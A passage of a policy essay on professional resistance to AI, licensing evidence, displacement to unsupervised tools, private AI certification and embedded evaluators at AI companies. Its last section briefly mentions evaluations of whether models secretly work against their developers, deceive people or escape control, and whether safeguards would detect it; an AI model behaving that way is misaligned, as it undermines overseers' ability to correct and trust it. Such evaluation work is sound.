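The fight over who may use AI also affects deployment safety, which depends on whether AI causes harm in use and whether someone can notice and stop that harm. A medical board that slows down an AI prescriber may protect one patient from a bad prescription renewal but lead another to use a chatbot that no doctor checks.

### Time to find faults

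Resistance can force a developer to release a new system to only a few people at first and have someone check its work. Every new system has faults that its makers haven't found. With these limits, people find the faults while they can still do little damage.

In Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals, reviewing physicians and outside researchers raised safety concerns in the first year, and the state removed several drugs from the trial. The state had planned the physicians' review before the medical board objected, but the board's protest probably brought the trial more scrutiny. Italy's data protection authority got quicker results in 2023, when it blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks. OpenAI restored the service with clearer information about its use of personal data, a way to object to that use, and an age check.

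But delay alone doesn't reveal an AI's mistakes. If an AI makes a dangerous mistake once in 5,000 renewals, reviewers would have to check about 15,000 renewals for a 95 percent chance of seeing even one. The AI in Utah completed fewer than 600 in nine months, so at that pace they would need more than 18 years. Delay can also lead to deaths. While Boston and Washington keep robotaxis out, people there keep driving themselves, and human drivers crashed about three times as often as Waymo's cars in the cities Teoh and colleagues studied.

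### Rules aimed at lost income

Lobbying is expensive, so it mostly comes from groups with something to lose. If a harm costs no organised group any income, nobody may press for a rule against it. For example, Illinois banned the sale of AI therapy, which competes with therapists, but the law may not cover the general chatbots that many distressed people confide in.

Professions reply that they know best what is dangerous, so a rule that protects their fees may also protect clients. If licensing does protect clients, stricter licensing should get them better work. Licensing laws now cover nearly 30 percent of American workers, including electricians, interior designers and people in at least 1,100 other occupations, according to NBER's *Consumers Value Reviews and Prices More Than They Do Licenses*.

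In *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (2020), Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues studied a large American website where people hire professionals for home improvements. Their data covered more than a million customer requests from 2015, in hundreds of job categories, according to JLC's *Research*. The website displayed professionals' licences after checking them. The date a licence appeared varied for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work, so the team could measure how customers responded to the licence itself.

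Customers paid little attention to licences compared with prices and other customers' reviews, and a separate consumer survey found the same. In the version published in 2024, Farronato and colleagues add some evidence that customers treat licences and reviews as substitutes.

Farronato and colleagues also compared states and occupations with stricter and looser rules. Where the rules were stricter, they found less competition and higher prices, but customers gave no better ratings and were no more likely to use the website again.

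This comparison is weaker than the one based on display dates, because states with strict rules may differ in other ways. Customer ratings also miss hidden dangers, such as new wiring that will start a fire in ten years. The study compares strict licensing with looser licensing, so it can't show what would happen if no license were required.

Evidence from childbirth is more favourable to licensing. American states and cities began to license midwives at different times between 1900 and 1940. In *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (2020), Anderson, Brown and colleagues estimated that licensing cut maternal deaths by roughly 7 percent. Mothers could not easily judge a midwife's training in advance, and a mistake could kill them.

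Advice about blood thinners is like midwifery in both respects, while a letter contesting a parking fine is more like fitting a tap. A rule meant to prevent harm would be strict about blood thinners and relaxed about parking fines, regardless of which profession lost income. Reviews can't replace licensing for AI advice if customers can't recognise a bad answer. For example, Graciela Dela Torre would probably have given a high rating to the chatbot that encouraged her to reopen a closed case.

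### Displacement to unsupervised tools

A ban works only on services the authorities can reach. Some users of a banned service give up, and others switch to a service the authorities can't reach (displacement).

Suppose 1,000 people use a supervised chatbot that gives dangerous advice to two of them, and an unsupervised tool would give it to six. If a ban on the chatbot makes 200 people switch to the tool and the rest stop using either, about one person gets dangerous advice instead of two. If 500 switch, three people do. With these numbers, the ban does more harm than good once over a third of users switch, even before counting the good advice lost by those who stop.

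Surveys suggest that many people would switch. Salesforce surveyed more than 14,000 workers in 14 countries in 2023, and 40 percent of those who used generative AI at work said they had used a tool their employer had banned. Salesforce has an interest in this result because it sells approved AI tools to companies, but a larger academic survey found similar behavior. The University of Melbourne and KPMG published that survey, of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, in 2025. Almost half of the employees admitted using AI in ways that broke company policy, such as putting confidential information into public chatbots, and 57 percent said they had hidden their use of AI. Hidden use is a safety problem because a manager can't check AI work that looks like an employee's own.

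These surveys don't show that bans caused most of the unapproved use. Only about two in five employees in the Melbourne survey said their workplace had any policy on generative AI, so many were simply using whatever was convenient.

Italy's block on ChatGPT gives better causal evidence. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) followed more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the block and then recovered, while more people in Italy used tools to bypass internet blocks.

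Companies can also switch to Chinese open-weight models. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of these models. The Record covered it in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The report's examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. When a company runs downloaded weights on its own computers, the developer can't watch for misuse or withdraw a faulty version. The chairs want to bar these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and warn that removing them later would take years.

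The report attributes the popularity of downloadable models to low cost, easy customisation and good performance. It therefore shows what companies could switch to if American models became harder to get, not that restrictions have already made them switch. A company that runs its own model can also supervise it closely. A hospital with a downloaded model could log every answer, which it can't do when its doctors secretly use a public chatbot on their phones.

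A restriction that some people can bypass may still protect the people most at risk. A programmer can get around a block in minutes by installing software, but a confused or very young user might not manage it.

### Safeguards lost with the old gatekeeper

When an incumbent loses to a newcomer, the public may lose a protection that nobody has yet replaced, as shareholders in money market funds found during the 2008 run. The incumbent's fee paid for both the service and the protection. A newcomer can charge less by leaving out the protection, and customers may not notice until something goes wrong.

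When AI bypasses a gatekeeper, people may not notice that a safeguard is gone even after someone is harmed. California began to require insurance for Uber drivers waiting for a ride request after a highly visible death. But a tenant who misses a court deadline because of a chatbot's mistake may never learn that they had a defence, and harm of this kind creates no public pressure to rebuild the safeguard.

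Many people had no safeguard to lose, though. Most low-income Americans with serious legal problems get too little help or none, so their alternative to a chatbot is usually no advice. This argument is much weaker for Dela Torre, who had a lawyer and dismissed him.

A legislature could avoid a gap in protection by listing the problems the old gatekeeper caught and deciding who will catch them before it removes the gatekeeper's role. When someone buys a flat in Germany, for example, software could check identities and mortgages against official registers. Someone would still have to find out whether a nervous buyer had understood the contract, and the law could reserve that task for a person while letting software make the rest cheaper.

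### Warnings from people with something to lose

Long resistance also makes an incumbent's warnings harder to believe. Suppose the public thinks a new product has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. An expert whose income is not at risk warns 90 percent of the time if it is dangerous and 10 percent of the time if it is safe. After her warning, people should put the chance of danger at 50 percent. An incumbent whose income is at risk warns 95 percent of the time if it is dangerous and 60 percent of the time if it is safe. His warning should raise the estimate only to about 15 percent, even if he is sincere every time.

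Gunderson, the bankers' president, had a self-interested motive when he correctly warned in 1981 that money market funds had no insurance, though nobody can tell how much that motive counted against him. In Utah, Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute attributed doctors' warnings about AI prescriptions mainly to economic fears.

Asking the public to ignore motives would be a mistake. In the example, 15 percent is the right answer, and people who believed every incumbent would reject many safe products. Incumbents can make themselves more credible by asking for rules that don't protect their income, or by saying in advance what evidence would satisfy them. The American College of Physicians partly did the latter when it named independent studies in real-world settings.

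### Dean Ball's argument against a central regulator

Ball (2025), a policy researcher, argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a central AI regulator would give every group threatened by AI a single place to lobby. He lists schools, health care, finance, lawyers and media companies among these groups. Because the regulator would have power over a technology that competes with all of them, he argues, it would become a "legal chokepoint". Any of them could ask it to slow AI down, make it less useful or require a licensed human to review outputs that compete with their profession's work. He cites a Nevada bill as an example of such a review requirement. He thinks elected legislators should settle these conflicts in the open because the choices are political rather than technical.

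Professions have sought review requirements, as Ball expected, but haven't needed a central regulator to get them. Illinois's legislature banned AI therapy, and New York's came close to passing a chatbot bill that went much further than the final version. Comin and Hobijn found that countries whose legislatures had more freedom of action tended to be slower to adopt technologies that had a close rival. A national regulator might resist pressure from a profession better than 50 legislatures that each hear from their own state bar.

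Ball's alternative has several steps:

- A government commission licenses several private bodies, which set safety and security standards and audit AI developers once a year.
- Developers choose whether to join and which body will certify them.
- A certified developer can't be sued for damages when someone else misuses its model to cause harm, unless it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
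- A private body can withdraw a developer's protection for breaking its standards.
- If a private body is negligent, the commission can revoke its licence, and every developer it certified loses protection.

The last step gives careful developers a reason to avoid a lax certifier, since another client's disaster could expose them to lawsuits. Ball would also limit the commission to risks of injury and lost or damaged property, and deny it broad rulemaking power. A publisher worried about its advertising income would then gain little by lobbying it.

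The protection covers misuse by others, such as fraud or hacking. A patient who took the wrong dose because a chatbot recommended it could presumably still sue, so the scheme does little about the bad advice that doctors and lawyers warn about.

Private overseers can also fall under the influence of the companies they oversee. Ball explains that companies often capture a government regulator without corruption, because officials meet them constantly and depend on their expertise. The same would be true of a private certifier, which would also need the companies' business. Because there are only a few frontier developers to certify, it might lose a large part of its income if one left. Ball concedes that at least some of the certifier's expertise would probably come from people in the industry, who might still have money in it. He suggests making them sell their holdings, keeping recent industry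 employees off the boards and capping the share of staff with an industry background. Even with these measures, the companies would still be paying the certifier. The threat of revocation may not be credible either, because officials would hesitate to expose several major companies to lawsuits over the fault of one.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much it can matter who pays an auditor. Factories there chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an alternative in which auditors were assigned to some factories at random, paid from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors became 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Ball's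 commission could assign and pay certifiers in the same way, but developers would then lose the choice among competing certifiers, which Ball considers a main advantage.

### Standards, trials, liability and compensation

The lesson from Gujarat also applies to the professions. If the panel deciding how many AI-read scans a doctor must check earned nothing from extra reviews, it would have no reason to require the excess reviews in Fooken and colleagues' model. It is hard to find people who understand the work but have no stake in it. Salaried doctors, retired lawyers or specialists from another state have less money at risk, though they may still share their colleagues' loyalties.

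A time-limited trial produces evidence that both sides can use, provided the state publishes the results. The state should decide beforehand what to measure, how many cases it needs and what would end the trial, or each side will interpret the results to suit itself. Utah's trial had phases and targets, but journalists had to obtain the figures from the state. If the company's permission expires when the trial ends unless legislators renew it, opponents only have to stall, which has worked well against robotaxi companies. Stalling helps the company instead if permission continues until legislators end it.

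Under liability law, a provider can sell a product without permission but must pay for the damage it causes, so the law targets harm rather than competition. Ball doubts that this suits frontier AI. He argues that judges and juries without technical expertise would set the first standards one case at a time, and that injured people would sue the richest company involved, even if another was more at fault. He cites estimates that only about half of the money awarded in such lawsuits reaches victims, compared with 85 percent in the federal programme for vaccine injuries.

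Ball compares AI developers with phone companies, which victims of telephone fraud can't sue. The comparison works for misuse, but not for bad advice, which the chatbot writes itself. Liability also doesn't address harm that people never discover, because they don't sue over it, and courts can't fix that.

Paying the losers would reduce their motive to resist. When the Australian state of Victoria opened its taxi trade to competition in 2017, it offered licence owners A$100,000 for their first licence and A$50,000 each for up to three more. It charged taxi and ride-hailing passengers a levy of about A$1 a trip. Owners who had bought near the peak, at around A$500,000, still lost heavily. But the state settled the payments as part of the reform, so owners didn't have to rely on the winners' promises, as losers do in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. Compensating lawyers or therapists would be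 harder, because they have no licence with a market price and nobody could tell which clients they had lost to AI. Paying one group to give up its rent can also encourage other groups to demand payment for theirs.

### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

In the autumn of 2026, two AI companies tried a different remedy by letting outside evaluators examine their work from the inside. People would have more reason to trust warnings from these evaluators, because no profession's fees depend on what they find.

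METR, a donation-funded nonprofit that tests frontier models, began working inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wanted to close the gap between what evaluators know about its systems and what the company knows. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can remove information in certain categories, such as customer data. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

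METR spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. Readers know roughly what the missing evidence concerned, but they have to take METR's word for much of the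 argument.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. Some METR staff have close friends at AI companies, and METR shares a research centre with some of those companies' employees. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take back. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that wanting to keep good relations with the companies had shaped its process. But in May, a METR (2026) review found that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the text. That counts against the claim that friendship has silenced METR, but not against Gyges's point about authority.

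In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations on 16 November, and their terms are narrower than those METR has at Anthropic.

| Assessor at OpenAI | Subject | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
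| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Covers only that training run in the first phase |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception and manipulation | Can't publish results about unreleased models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the group's access is not "employee-like". Transluce has six weeks and takes no payment, while OpenAI approves its staff and decides on requests for more access. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove confidential information from its report, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full version. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working for four months, with the right to explain publicly what it could not examine.

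In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expected to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz concludes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the programme breaks Altman's promise but is still welcome, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it.

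By early December Apollo Research was using its right to complain, saying OpenAI had narrowed the pilot so far that it might be unable to reach a conclusion, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). The dispute shows that the right to speak is valuable, but that an assessor can do little else when a company limits its access.

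Anthropic compares its arrangement with the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. But a bank examiner works for a government that can fine or restrict the bank, while METR and the OpenAI assessors have access only with the companies' permission and can publish but can't stop a release. A law could guarantee their access and require them to send an uncensored report to a public authority with the power to act. Companies could still keep their secrets from competitors.

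Even with that power, these evaluators would answer only some of the questions the professions have raised. OpenAI's assessors mostly look for models that deceive people or escape control during training and internal use. They don't test whether a chatbot counts the days on an eviction notice correctly or asks about a new stomach pain before renewing a blood thinner. An evaluator would need a sample of real conversations and a way to learn what happened to the users afterwards to judge these things. Those users would have to agree to let a stranger read their conversations.
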